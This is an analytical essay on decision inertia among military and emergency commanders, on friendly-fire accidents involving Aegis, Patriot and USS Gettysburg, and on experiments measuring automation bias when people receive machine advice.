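Officials used the eight months before the order to gather intelligence and rehearse, so the delay was not obviously inertia. By late April, advisers still disagreed about who was in the house, and another month of watching might well not have settled the question. Alison, Palasinski and colleagues credit the lack of acute time pressure with allowing a thorough assessment, and note that it also created the potential for inertia. But they made that judgment knowing the outcome. If bin Laden had moved house in March, the same months of preparation might now be a standard example of indecision. Applying the model to famous cases shows that it can describe them, which is a weaker result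 than predicting who will fail to decide.

### An air disaster with 194 participants

Alison, Power and colleagues (2015), in *Decision inertia*, looked for conditions that predict inaction in a two-day exercise. The 194 participants, three of them military, came from 14 agencies, including the police, fire and ambulance services, transport, utilities and local government. The scenario was a collision of two aeroplanes above a city airport, after which one hit a residential tower and the other a power station. Each agency's staff worked in a separate room, and the senior "gold" commanders shared another. Participants sent messages through a logged chat system and marked each as seeking information, a decision or an action.

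Five experienced outsiders then identified six issues on which the agencies had needed to work together. The researchers expected trouble when an issue had no deadline, involved more than two agencies, or lacked a clear goal from the gold commanders. They measured cooperation by the share of messages about an issue that concerned other agencies and not just the sender's own.

| Issue | No deadline | More than two agencies | No clear goal | Share of messages between agencies |
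|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating resources | Yes | Yes | Yes | 19% |
| Sorting casualties | Yes | Yes | Yes | 42% |
| Failed communications | No | Yes | Yes | 50% |
| Siting a reception centre | Yes | No | No | 59% |
| Emergency evacuation | No | Yes | Yes | 60% |
| Handing over to local government | Yes | No | No | 78% |

Only the two issues with all three barriers fell below half. On resources, the fire service asked about its own foam reserves and the ambulance service about its spare capacity. On the reception centre, the gold commanders stated what they wanted and put the local authority in charge, and the messages shifted towards carrying this out.

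The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on only six issues. The correlation between the number of barriers and the number of messages between agencies was −0.54, which could easily be chance (p = 0.27). The table also shows that every issue involving more than two agencies lacked a clear goal, while the other two issues had neither barrier, so the exercise can't separate the effect of involving more agencies from the effect of lacking a clear goal. The best-handled issue had no deadline, so a missing deadline did not prevent cooperation by itself.

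The outcome measure is also indirect. Alison and colleagues counted messages rather than lives saved or minutes lost, and they acknowledge that participants may have thought the chat system was mainly for requesting information. Only three participants in the exercise were military, so its results are at most a hint about an army headquarters. Most usefully, they suggest that senior commanders may be able to prompt action by saying what they want and who should do it.

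### What commanders are afraid of

*Redundant Deliberation about Negative Consequences* (Power and Alison, 2017) examines hesitation more closely through interviews with 31 commanders from north-west England: 15 from the fire service, 12 from the police and 4 from the ambulance service. Each had served at least 15 years and described a difficult decision with serious consequences that would have been very hard to reverse. The interviewers took them back through it in detail, for 99 minutes on average.

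The commanders wanted to save life and to avoid making things worse, but these aims conflicted. They pictured injured colleagues if they acted and a growing incident if they held back. They also considered consequences that might follow months or years later, such as public criticism, legal proceedings, damaged relations with other services and lasting harm to their organisation's reputation. One police commander said such decisions were "clouded by some of the consequences, which are not really about public safety".

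That officer was describing accountability, the expectation that others will judge the decision and reward or punish it. Alison, Palasinski and colleagues cite research in which accountability led people to take in more information without first considering whether it was relevant, and shifted their attention from the task to protecting themselves, although in principle it should encourage care. In counter-terrorism simulations that van den Heuvel, Alison and Crego ran with police, officers commonly waited until the last minute to declare the incident "critical", which would have activated other organisations' procedures.

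Anticipated regret works in a similar way, and it depends on mutability, which is how easily people can imagine a different ending. If hostage-takers are willing to negotiate, almost any death will look preventable afterwards. If they are determined to kill and there is no time to intervene, observers will blame the commander less. The fear of regret may therefore be strongest where the commander's choice could make the most difference.

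These interviews show how hesitation feels to commanders, but they can't show how common it is. Power and Alison deliberately did not count how many commanders raised each theme, because they had not asked everyone the same questions. *Group processes and interoperability*, a study of Britain's response to COVID-19, notes that this line of research tends to focus on how individuals think and to neglect groups. That matters for a headquarters, where a decision can stall even among decisive officers if none of them knows who is supposed to make it.

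### Soldiers and the values they will not trade

For their 2020 analysis, Shortland, Alison and colleagues used the same method to interview members of the US armed forces. They sorted the influences on a least-worst decision into features of the incident, such as its size and duration, and outside pressures, such as resources and political agendas. They argued that theories of high-stakes choice had left these out. A captain may see exactly what is happening in a village but still hesitate because he doesn't know what his government will tolerate.

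The fullest account is *Conflict: How Soldiers Make Impossible Decisions*, for which Shortland, Alison and Joseph Moran drew on interviews with veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan. According to RealClearHistory's *Inside How Soldiers Make Decisions in Combat*, the book describes how uncertainty, stress, emotion and risk make choices hard, and how soldiers fail to act when they spend too long analysing their options. It also argues that soldiers choose among bad options by using sacred or protected values, which are commitments, such as never abandoning a wounded comrade, that people refuse to trade for ordinary gains.

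A protected value can end deliberation by ruling out an option. If leaving a comrade is unthinkable, the only question is how to reach him. But it can also prolong deliberation when it conflicts with a second protected value, for instance if reaching him requires firing into a crowd. Shortland and Alison (2019), in *Colliding sacred values*, used interviews with combat veterans to develop a theory of least-worst choice. They presented it as a theory that further studies could test and refute, which is appropriate because it relies on people's memories.

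An officer's interview in *Police Perfection*, a study of police decisions, gives an example of a value breaking the loop. A man with an odd gait was coming towards her and not listening. In SAFE-T's terms, her assessment was that something was wrong with him, though she didn't know what. Her options were to leave or deal with him, and she badly wanted to leave. Execution stalled for a moment, and she and whoever was with her began to retreat. Then she told herself "this is your job", which ruled out leaving. Duty settled the choice without any new information about the man. It might do the same for a soldier, though a soldier may also have orders and comrades to consider.

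People may be more willing to trade important values than the word "sacred" suggests. In an experiment described by UC Santa Barbara, Ricardo Guzmán and colleagues gave people a moral dilemma that allowed compromises. In the dilemma, bombing civilians would end a war sooner by forcing a surrender, which would save soldiers. Many people judged it morally right to sacrifice some civilians to save some soldiers. The dilemma was hypothetical, and a commander would have to obey the law, which forbids bombing civilians to break a country's morale.

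How people think about such a conflict may also affect which side they take. *Choice processes and their consequences in morally conflicting military decisions* (Krosch, Figner and Weber, 2011) found that people who reasoned analytically tended to follow the military ethic, while people who relied on feeling tended to follow the humanitarian one. Those who used both at once and got opposite answers found the decision harder and worried more afterwards. That worry can do lasting damage, and *Moral Medical Decision-Making* (Shortland, McGarry and Merizalde) drew on the military research to warn of psychological harm to health workers whose experiences in the pandemic violated deeply held values.

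### Does power make soldiers hesitate?

Laboratory studies usually find that power makes people quicker and bolder. *Avoidant authority* (2023) tested the hypothesis that power has the opposite effect on least-worst decisions, where it brings blame. The study involved 234 US Army soldiers at three bases. Their average age was 32, and most had deployed to a war. The soldiers made two decisions in each of eight scenarios, five of them military. Every decision offered one option that would advance the goal and one that avoided any action that might harm others. In each scenario, the researchers assigned soldiers the role of either a company commander or a battalion commander, the higher rank. Afterwards, the soldiers rated how much power they had felt, from 0 to 100.

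The assigned rank made no reliable difference to which option soldiers chose. Soldiers who felt more powerful chose the avoidant option slightly more often in the military scenarios. By the study's estimate, a soldier with an even chance of choosing it would have about a 53.5 per cent chance if they felt 20 points more powerful. Because soldiers rated their power after deciding, the choice may have influenced the rating. The researchers concluded that power made soldiers more avoidant, which is a stronger claim than their figures support.

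Soldiers with the higher rank found the decisions a little harder, by 1.3 points on a scale where the average was about 16. The researchers also reported that power affected speed, but neither rank nor how powerful soldiers felt reliably predicted decision time. More confident soldiers did decide faster.

The sample is much closer to military command than the one in the air-disaster exercise, but the test provides little evidence about inertia. Participants had to choose between two options and took about six seconds on average, so nobody could keep deliberating until the opportunity had gone. Avoidance is also not always a mistake, since a soldier who declines to fire may have judged correctly.

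There is also direct evidence that police and soldiers are not interchangeable. *Effect of changing threat conditions on police and military commanders' preferences* reports a simulation in which the two groups seemed to feel different pressures to act urgently and offensively as the threat changed. A remedy that works for one group may therefore need separate testing on the other.

### What experience and training changed

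The commanders Power and Alison interviewed said that experience and a sense of responsibility gave them the confidence to act. One said he had never felt he had enough information at an incident, and had learned to trust his own judgement. But selection may partly explain the link between experience and confidence, because officers who froze repeatedly may not have stayed in command for long.

May, Palace and colleagues (2025), in *Virtue, Choice, and Storytelling*, tried a quicker intervention. Their 119 participants were mostly young women, recruited through social media and a scheme that gives credits for taking part in research, and only six had any experience of emergency decisions. In an immersive simulation, a man in a suicide vest held four hostages while an injured woman lay nearby. Participants could save the woman but might then lack the time and resources to rescue the hostages.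 Some read that their job was to save as many people as possible. Others read the same instruction with a "grim" addition, which included the words "It is okay that you may only be able to save a few", and this version reduced inertia.

May and colleagues attribute this to the story's focus on consequences. A simpler explanation is that participants learned from the addition which loss was acceptable, which left them less to decide. Senior commanders can give the same permission in advance by stating what risk they will accept, as American targeting doctrine already advises. It is unknown whether this would work as well on a colonel who expects an inquiry.

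In *The Effect of a 3-Minute Mindfulness Intervention*, a mindfulness exercise made 398 online volunteers faster to decide and more willing to act overall. Among those who habitually look for the best possible option, however, greater mindfulness was associated with slower and more avoidant choices. That is a problem for any standard remedy, because staff training encourages officers to look for the best option.

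### What a decision-support system could change

None of these studies gave commanders an AI tool, so their implications for decision support are inferences. The clearest is that better facts can help officers agree on what to do even if they still disagree about values. Suppose software combines sensor data and shows that the house from which the enemy is firing probably holds one civilian, not five. Bombing now has a harm score of 1. Storming scores 2 if the staff count soldiers' and civilians' deaths equally, and more if they give soldiers extra weight. Officers who disagreed about the weight may now agree on bombing, at least if the law still permits it.

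Software could also help by showing when no new information will arrive in time. If the next drone pass is 40 minutes away and the platoon can hold out for 20, a display showing this gives the commander a reason to stop waiting. The same tool could have the opposite effect if it answers every question instantly. A commander who dreads the choice can always ask for one more analysis, and because each answer will feel like progress, the time the tool saved would be spent on further analysis.

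A system might find an option that avoids the conflict, such as using smoke to cover the platoon's withdrawal. This is probably the most valuable thing it could do. Guzmán's experiment suggests that people may also welcome compromises, but a compromise can be worse than either extreme. For example, sending half the responders into the station might put them in danger without saving many of the wounded.

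If no such option exists, more choices may deepen the inertia. A commander who compares every pair makes one comparison for two options but 28 for eight. The inertia would presumably be worst for people who insist on finding the best option. A ranked list solves this by giving the commander a point at which to stop comparing, but it may end the deliberation too soon. Any ranking of the storming and bombing options depends on how soldiers' lives are weighed against civilians', whether or not the screen shows that weighting. A commander who dreads the choice may also welcome the top option as a way to share the blame. Choosing it for that reason could look like automation bias even if the commander doubts the machine.

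A better display would leave the weight open and show the value at which the answer changes. For the original house, it would show that bombing causes less harm only if a soldier's death counts as more than 2.5 times as bad as a civilian's. The commander would still have to decide whether it does. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, that decision is judgement rather than prediction, so better software won't settle it.

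Two other findings suggest risks that these studies did not test with AI. Krosch and colleagues linked analytic thinking to the military ethic, so a screen full of numbers might push a commander towards the mission even if it recommended nothing. Power and Alison found that commanders coped well with colleagues they knew to be unreliable, because they gave them other jobs, but not knowing whether to trust someone derailed decisions. A new AI model could cause the same distraction if nobody has yet learned how it fails.

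Researchers could test much of this by giving experienced officers the same incidents with two options, eight unranked options or eight ranked ones. They would record whether each officer acted before the opportunity passed and could say which harm they had accepted. Waiting would have to be the right choice in some incidents, because otherwise the hastiest officers would score best.

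## Air-defence crews and their machines

Air-defence crews have been making decisions in minutes with automated help for longer than anyone else in military command. Accidents involving the warship system Aegis and the land-based system Patriot are unusually useful evidence because the equipment records its measurements, which investigators can compare with what the crew believed.

### USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

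The cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai with 290 people aboard. Military aircraft also used the airport, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. Seven minutes after takeoff, the cruiser's crew shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing everyone on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), he compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. The times below are local.

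| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew believed | What Captain Rogers could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:47 | Aircraft 87 km away, heading for the ship, sending a civilian code | "Unknown, assumed enemy", the routine label | Nothing yet, as he was directing the gun battle |
| 09:50 | 63 km, 6,160 feet and climbing, same code | An F-14, after one operator saw a military code | Spoken reports, while one of his two guns jammed |
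| 09:51 | About 54 km, 7,000 feet | An F-14, though one officer called out that it might be an airliner | He raised a hand to acknowledge the officer |
| 09:52 | 37 km, about 10,000 feet | An F-14 ignoring radio warnings | He held fire and had a radar beam aimed at the aircraft |
| 09:53 | 30 km, 11,230 feet | An F-14, soon reported to be descending | More spoken reports |
| 09:54 | 19 km, 12,950 feet, still climbing | An F-14 diving at the ship | He had already turned the firing key |

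The crew took the airliner for an F-14 because of a reading from the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a radio signal and reads the code that an aircraft's transponder sends back. Civil and military aircraft both use Mode III codes, but the crew associated the Mode II code 1100 with Iranian F-14s. An operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and pointed a separate IFF display at it. That display kept receiving signals from the same patch of sky until someone moved it by hand, and the operator left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Fogarty concluded that the display had probably picked up a military aircraft parked at the airfield, whose signal travelled unusually far in that day's weather. The operator announced an F-14, and another crew member typed the label onto the large screen that the captain was watching.

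A sailor looked for the flight in the airline timetable but missed it. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the US Navy's historical command, attributes this partly to the dark room, the flight's delay and the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai.

The reports of a dive are harder to explain. The large screens could not show altitude, which appeared only on a small readout at each console. The petty officer who called out the falling altitude had a readout in front of him that must have shown it rising. Navy doctors suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he was so sure of an attack that he unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have mistaken the range, which was falling, for the altitude.

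Cox has another explanation. Aegis first gave the airliner the track number 4474, then changed it to 4131 and reassigned 4474 to an American jet far away. When Rogers asked about 4474, he got an accurate report about the American jet, which was descending at 450 knots. Fogarty ruled out one kind of track mix-up, in which two aircraft share a number on the data link between ships. But his timeline shows an operator briefly selecting track 4474 at 09:52, when it was 200 kilometres away and flying at 448 knots. The airliner never went much above 380 knots, yet the ship later reported its speed as 445. The closeness of that figure to 448 makes Cox's account plausible, at least for the speed.

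Some of the crew's memories were certainly wrong. Several remembered the aircraft being at about 7,800 feet when the ship fired, but the tapes show that its wreckage fell through that height 33 seconds after the missiles hit.

Fogarty calculated that Rogers had about 3 minutes 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. General George Crist, who reviewed the findings, estimated that he really had under a minute to decide, since he spent most of the time on the gunboats. The decision came 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, which was still enough time for someone to look at a readout. Rogers had moved his most trusted air-defence officer to the seat beside him, and this officer passed on the report of a dive without checking his own console. He told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The move had also put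 an inexperienced officer in his old post, which removed a second check.

Rogers had planned to fire when the aircraft was 37 kilometres away, but he waited until it was at about half that distance. Nobody used the extra time to test the belief that it was an F-14.

### Did Aegis identify the airliner?

Later retellings often describe this as a case of people ignoring a machine that was right. According to MiGFlug's *The Iran Air 655 Tragedy*, Aegis correctly identified the flight as a climbing aircraft with a civilian code. In EBSCO's version, the IFF equipment reported a commercial airliner.

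The first version is accurate about what Aegis measured, but "identified" is too strong. A climb and a Mode III code are consistent with either an airliner or a fighter, because military aircraft can also send Mode III codes. Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior American officer, wrote in his review that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to recognise types of aircraft. The EBSCO version goes further from the record, since no equipment on the ship reported an airliner. The large screen showed F-14 because a person had entered it.

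In the U.S. Department of Defense report, Fogarty and Crowe differ on whether better use of the data would have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone. Crowe doubted that the altitude would have been decisive, because an attacker could still have struck from that height.

The frigate USS Sides offers a partial test, because her crew was tracking the same aircraft from about 30 kilometres further east. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, her specialists correctly read the transponder code as commercial. Her captain, David Carlson, judged the aircraft harmless because it was climbing, was sending out no fighter radar signals and was on a course that would not bring it close to his ship. He was also not in a gun battle. Cox adds that Carlson kept his correct assessment to himself because he assumed that Vincennes, with her far better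 Aegis radar, had a clearer picture.

The ship's own actions also caused some of the time pressure. Crowe blamed Iran for starting the surface fight and for letting an airliner fly into it, but Cox recounts that Rogers turned back towards the gunboats at full speed after one of them fired near his helicopter, and entered Iranian waters against standing orders. Crowe noted that Aegis normally gives a crew extra time by detecting aircraft at long range, and that operating close to an airfield removes this advantage. An aircraft closing at 11 kilometres a minute takes half an hour to arrive if the radar first detects it at 330 kilometres, but the crew had less than eight minutes' warning of the airliner from Bandar Abbas.

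### What the Navy tried afterwards

The shootdown led to Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a US Navy research programme that ran through the 1990s. One branch produced the experimental display that Morrison and colleagues tested. The display's height history and its list of evidence for and against a threat directly address what went wrong on Vincennes. Crowe had asked for the large screen to show whether a contact was climbing or descending.

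The other branch trained teams. Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty taught crews to notice when colleagues were overloaded and to pass them information before they asked for it, while the leader gave short summaries of the situation. In their 1999 paper *Adaptive Team Coordination*, crews performed better after this training than before it, and better than a control group. Kimberly Smith-Jentsch and colleagues found that teamwork also improved when crews spent the debriefing after exercises reviewing how they had exchanged information and backed each other up, instead of listening to an instructor go through the events in order.

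Marvin Cohen, Jared Freeman and Bryan Thompson trained individual officers to treat an assessment as a story and look for facts that didn't fit. In one exercise, the instructor says an infallible crystal ball has shown the assessment to be wrong, and the officer has to explain the same facts another way. Trained officers noticed more conflicting evidence and thought of more alternatives. On Vincennes, this training might have prompted someone to ask what else could explain a silent aircraft climbing along an airway.

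All of these gains come from simulator studies of fairly small groups. Accidental shootdowns are too rare for anyone to show that the training prevents them. Its benefit presumably fades when crews stop practising together.

### Patriot, 2003

Patriot crews made nearly the opposite mistake during the invasion of Iraq. Their batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. Its transponder was not answering, probably because of a power failure. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reconstructed the engagement from the battery's side:

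1. The display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The software had inferred this from the aircraft's speed and flight path.
2. The crew believed the symbol. Their training had covered generic threats and had done little to prepare them for false alarms.
3. They queried the aircraft's IFF and got no reply. The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they had no direct link to the headquarters that could have told them more.
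4. After about a minute, they fired in self-defence. Both men in the Tornado died.

On 2 April 2003, Patriot displays showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied Patriot for the US Army, describes what followed in his 2017 paper *Patriot Wars*. An officer at battalion headquarters told a battery to bring its launchers to readiness, intending only that it prepare to fire. But the battery was in automatic mode, so once the launchers were ready, they would fire at a ballistic missile without a further order. The battery fired and killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, although nobody had, in the ordinary sense, decided to shoot.

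Between the two incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft. He damaged the radar and hurt no one.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found three main causes in its 2005 report on Patriot's performance. The IFF equipment worked poorly, batteries had too little information about the wider airspace, and the army ran Patriot largely automatically, with operators trained to trust the software. The Board thought this approach made sense against heavy missile attack, but in Iraq coalition pilots flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles.

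With those numbers, even very good software would produce a large share of false alarms. Suppose it mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile and never misses a real one. Over 41,000 flights it would show about four false missiles beside the nine real ones, so almost a third of the missiles on the screen would be friendly aircraft. An operator who had trained with simulated attacks, in which nearly every missile symbol stood for a missile, would expect almost none of them to be friendly.

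Hawley argues more broadly that supervising an automated system takes more expertise than operating it by hand. Supervisors spend long periods watching nothing happen, then have perhaps a minute to decide whether the machine has made a mistake. To do that, they have to know how it classifies targets and where it goes wrong. He says the army had instead treated automation as a reason to train people less. He concludes that an automated weapon supervised by an under-trained crew is in practice a fully automatic one. The Board similarly recommended giving operators more control over engagements.

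*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed by the time a system enters service. That is partly right, since no crew could make Patriot's symbols more reliable, but commanders can change the operating mode, the rules for using it and the crew's training without redesigning the system.

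### USS Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

The cruiser Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier Harry S. Truman and its accompanying warships when it fired at two of the carrier's jets over the Red Sea. The US Navy released its heavily redacted command investigation in December 2025. The timeline below combines accounts of the investigation from TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

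| When | What the equipment did | What the crew knew or believed | What the captain could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preceding weeks | The IFF system and the Link 16 data link, which shares positions between ships and aircraft, failed repeatedly | Crew members did not properly report the faults upwards | The state of his equipment and the skill of his crew |
| Night of 21–22 December | The ship reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar on the group's warning aircraft also had trouble | The team did not understand when the strike aircraft would return, or by what route, and the watch was changing | The strike plan, which his ship had not helped to write |
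| Shortly before 02:00 | Returning jets appeared as "unknown" | Houthi anti-ship missiles were coming in | Whatever his team could tell him in a few minutes |
| About a minute later | A second jet approached | Another missile was coming in | Almost nothing new |

The first missile destroyed an F/A-18F just after its two crew members ejected. Both survived. The crew of the second jet saw another missile turn towards them, and their pilot lit the afterburners. The missile passed about 30 metres from the jet.

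The crew on watch did not know that the IFF system, which should have marked the jets as friendly, was not working, so they could not allow for the fault when they got no friendly reply. Similar faults affected Aegis ships generally, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting them.

Investigators nevertheless held the captain responsible. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*, they judged his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available. They found that he had low situation awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. They also criticised people up and down the chain of command for relying too heavily on information from the ship's technology.

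The Navy singled out a lack of "forceful backup", its term for subordinates who persistently speak up when they think a superior is about to make a mistake. Some calls to cease fire went out, but the crew ignored or did not hear them. On Vincennes, one officer had suggested that the aircraft was an airliner and got a raised hand in reply. TADMUS training was meant to strengthen this kind of backup. But Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, and a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten days of joint training to two. Seck (2025), in *Five minutes of chaos*, likewise traces the error to a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

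### Good data, bad data

Vincennes's crew overrode good altitude data, and the Patriot crews trusted a bad classification. Gettysburg's crew had both problems. They took missing identification as a sign of a threat, and they also failed to use information that pointed the other way. (Vincennes was not a pure case either, since her crew's error began with a stray code on a display.)

General advice to trust the machine more, or less, would therefore have helped one crew and harmed another. A crew needs to know which kind of information it is looking at, because a measurement, an inference and a colleague's guess can look equally reliable on a screen. Aegis accurately measured the airliner's altitude, Patriot inferred that the Tornado was a missile, and a person on Vincennes typed "F-14". Experiments on automation bias test how readily people accept such outputs.

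The accidents also give uneven support to the claim that lack of time makes human control meaningless. Rogers's team could have read the altitude in two seconds. Another minute could have helped the Tornado battery, but only if it had a working link to someone who knew where the Tornado was. Gettysburg's crew needed to learn about the broken IFF system hours before anyone had to decide. In each of these three cases, a few more minutes in the same room with the same information might have changed little. The F/A-18 case over Iraq supports the critics' claim better, because automatic mode turned an order to get ready into an attack.

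### The attacks that crews stopped

The machines involved in accidents have also worked as intended. The Defense Science Board credited Patriot with eight confirmed intercepts and one probable intercept against the nine ballistic missiles it engaged in 2003. A ballistic missile near the end of its flight can travel more than a kilometre a second, so one that is 30 kilometres away may land in under half a minute, which is too little time for a crew to work out an intercept by hand.

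More than 30 American warships took part in sustained fighting in the Red Sea campaign of 2023–2025, according to officers quoted by TWZ, and regularly shot down Houthi missiles and drones. In January 2024 a cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx, an automatic gun, destroyed it. A missile flying at just under the speed of sound covers that distance in roughly five seconds. Eckstein (2024) reports in *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* that the Navy and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, sent software updates to the destroyers while the attacks continued.

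Crews can also fail by not firing. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The crew had tracked the aircraft but never fired, and the ship's Phalanx anti-missile gun was not in automatic mode. Rear Admiral Fogarty, who investigated the USS Vincennes's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in July 1988, listed the Stark among the things on the mind of the Vincennes's captain, Will Rogers.

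The two errors rarely cost the same. Let p be the chance that a contact is hostile, A the deaths expected if the crew wrongly holds fire, and B the deaths if it wrongly fires. Counting all lives equally, firing saves lives on average when

p > B / (A + B)

If A is 37, as on the Stark, and the contact might be an airliner with 290 people aboard, the crew should be about 89 per cent sure it is hostile before firing. If the only innocent possibility is a jet with a crew of two, 5 per cent is enough. This calculation leaves out the law, the loss of the ship and the damage done by killing one's own side, but it shows why the suggestion of an airliner deserved more of a response than a raised hand. It also means that a crew protecting a ship full of people from ambiguous contacts may sometimes hit a friendly jet even when it decides well, though Gettysburg's investigators did not think this was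 what happened in her case.

### Friendly fire in the 2026 Iran war

American forces have lost at least four aircraft to friendly fire in the war with Iran. Three were F-15E fighters that went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during Iranian missile and drone attacks. All six crew members ejected safely. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that the US Congressional Research Service lists all three as friendly-fire losses.

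Who fired, and why, is less certain. Early statements pointed to Kuwaiti air defences, which suggested another accident like those involving the Patriot. Press reports citing unnamed sources then blamed the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18. Ryan noted at the time, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, that officials had not publicly confirmed this.

The fourth was an F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December, after several Iranian drone and missile attacks on shipping and American forces. The pilot ejected and was rescued. Two days later, US Central Command gave a preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The full investigation is still under way, and Central Command has not said whether the other aircraft's crew relied on their own identification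 or on information from elsewhere when they fired.

These losses confirm that friendly fire remains a danger when drones, missiles and friendly jets share the same sky. They provide little evidence yet about automation, because no official finding has attributed any of the four to an automatic mode, a faulty display or an AI tool. If fighter crews fired in both incidents, the comparison with Vincennes and Patriot is also loose.

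## When people follow or reject machine advice

Accident investigators see only the decisions that went wrong, so they can't say how often people follow a machine's advice. Experimenters can measure this by giving hundreds of people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how many follow it. Experiments with soldiers and cadets have mostly found less deference than critics of AI-enabled speed would predict, since their argument implies that hurried officers will approve nearly everything. But very few experiments on machine advice have varied how much time people had.

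### Why an accurate aid can be harder to check

Automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's output, produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, such as approving a strike on a bus because software has labelled it a missile launcher. An officer who misses a real launcher because the software raised no alarm commits an error of omission. Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people reject a machine's advice when following it would have been better.

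The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation bias in 1996 as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that people rely on the machine instead of looking for and checking information themselves. Much of the early research involved pilots. In 2004 Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, examined the problem in time-critical systems, including military command and control. She advised against high levels of automation in such systems because conditions change quickly and no decision aid is perfectly reliable.

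Making an aid more accurate may lead people to miss more of its remaining errors. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. One likely reason is that reviewers find errors less often when they check. If each check takes two minutes and the aid is wrong once in 10 cases, a reviewer finds an error for every 20 minutes of checking. If the aid is wrong once in 200 cases, finding one takes nearly seven hours, and most people would stop trying well before then.

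The figures below are invented, but they show how the total can move in either direction.

| Aid's error rate | Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Share the reviewer catches | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 5% | 50 | 40% | 30 |
| 1% | 10 | 10% | 9 |

Halving the aid's error rate increases the total number of mistakes here, because the reviewer's attention falls faster than the error rate. When the aid's error rate reaches 1 per cent, there are fewer total mistakes than at the start, although the reviewer now contributes almost nothing. Automation bias can therefore be high even when total mistakes are few.

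### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Lauren Kahn, now at CSET, ran the largest experiment with a military task. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; final journal version 2024), they surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. The Russian and Chinese samples covered only city dwellers.

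Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, judging by the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had 10 seconds for each of the first five aircraft, which were partly hidden, and 7 seconds for each of the last five, which were harder to make out.

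After most answers, participants received a second opinion from a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing, and randomly chose whether the advice would be right. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on their background in AI, a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background changed their answers 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with a modest background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate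 their grasp of it. The estimates for people with the most background are less certain than the rest, because about three-quarters of the sample scored below 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Confidence in their own ability also affected whether people changed their answers. Those who had identified none of the practice aircraft correctly changed their answers over 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, while those who had identified all five did so 18 per cent of the time. People followed an adviser described as a well-tested human more readily than one described as a well-tested AI, but they followed an untested AI more readily than an untested human.

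Much of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. The average participant had identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The 23 per cent therefore measures how easily advice moved people, but is weak evidence of how often it misled them.

### What the West Point percentages count

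In May 2025 Horowitz and Kahn, with Laura Resnick Samotin, ran the same experiment at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares 236 cadets with 702 people from the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. For this comparison, the researchers counted errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could confirm the answer by looking at the picture.

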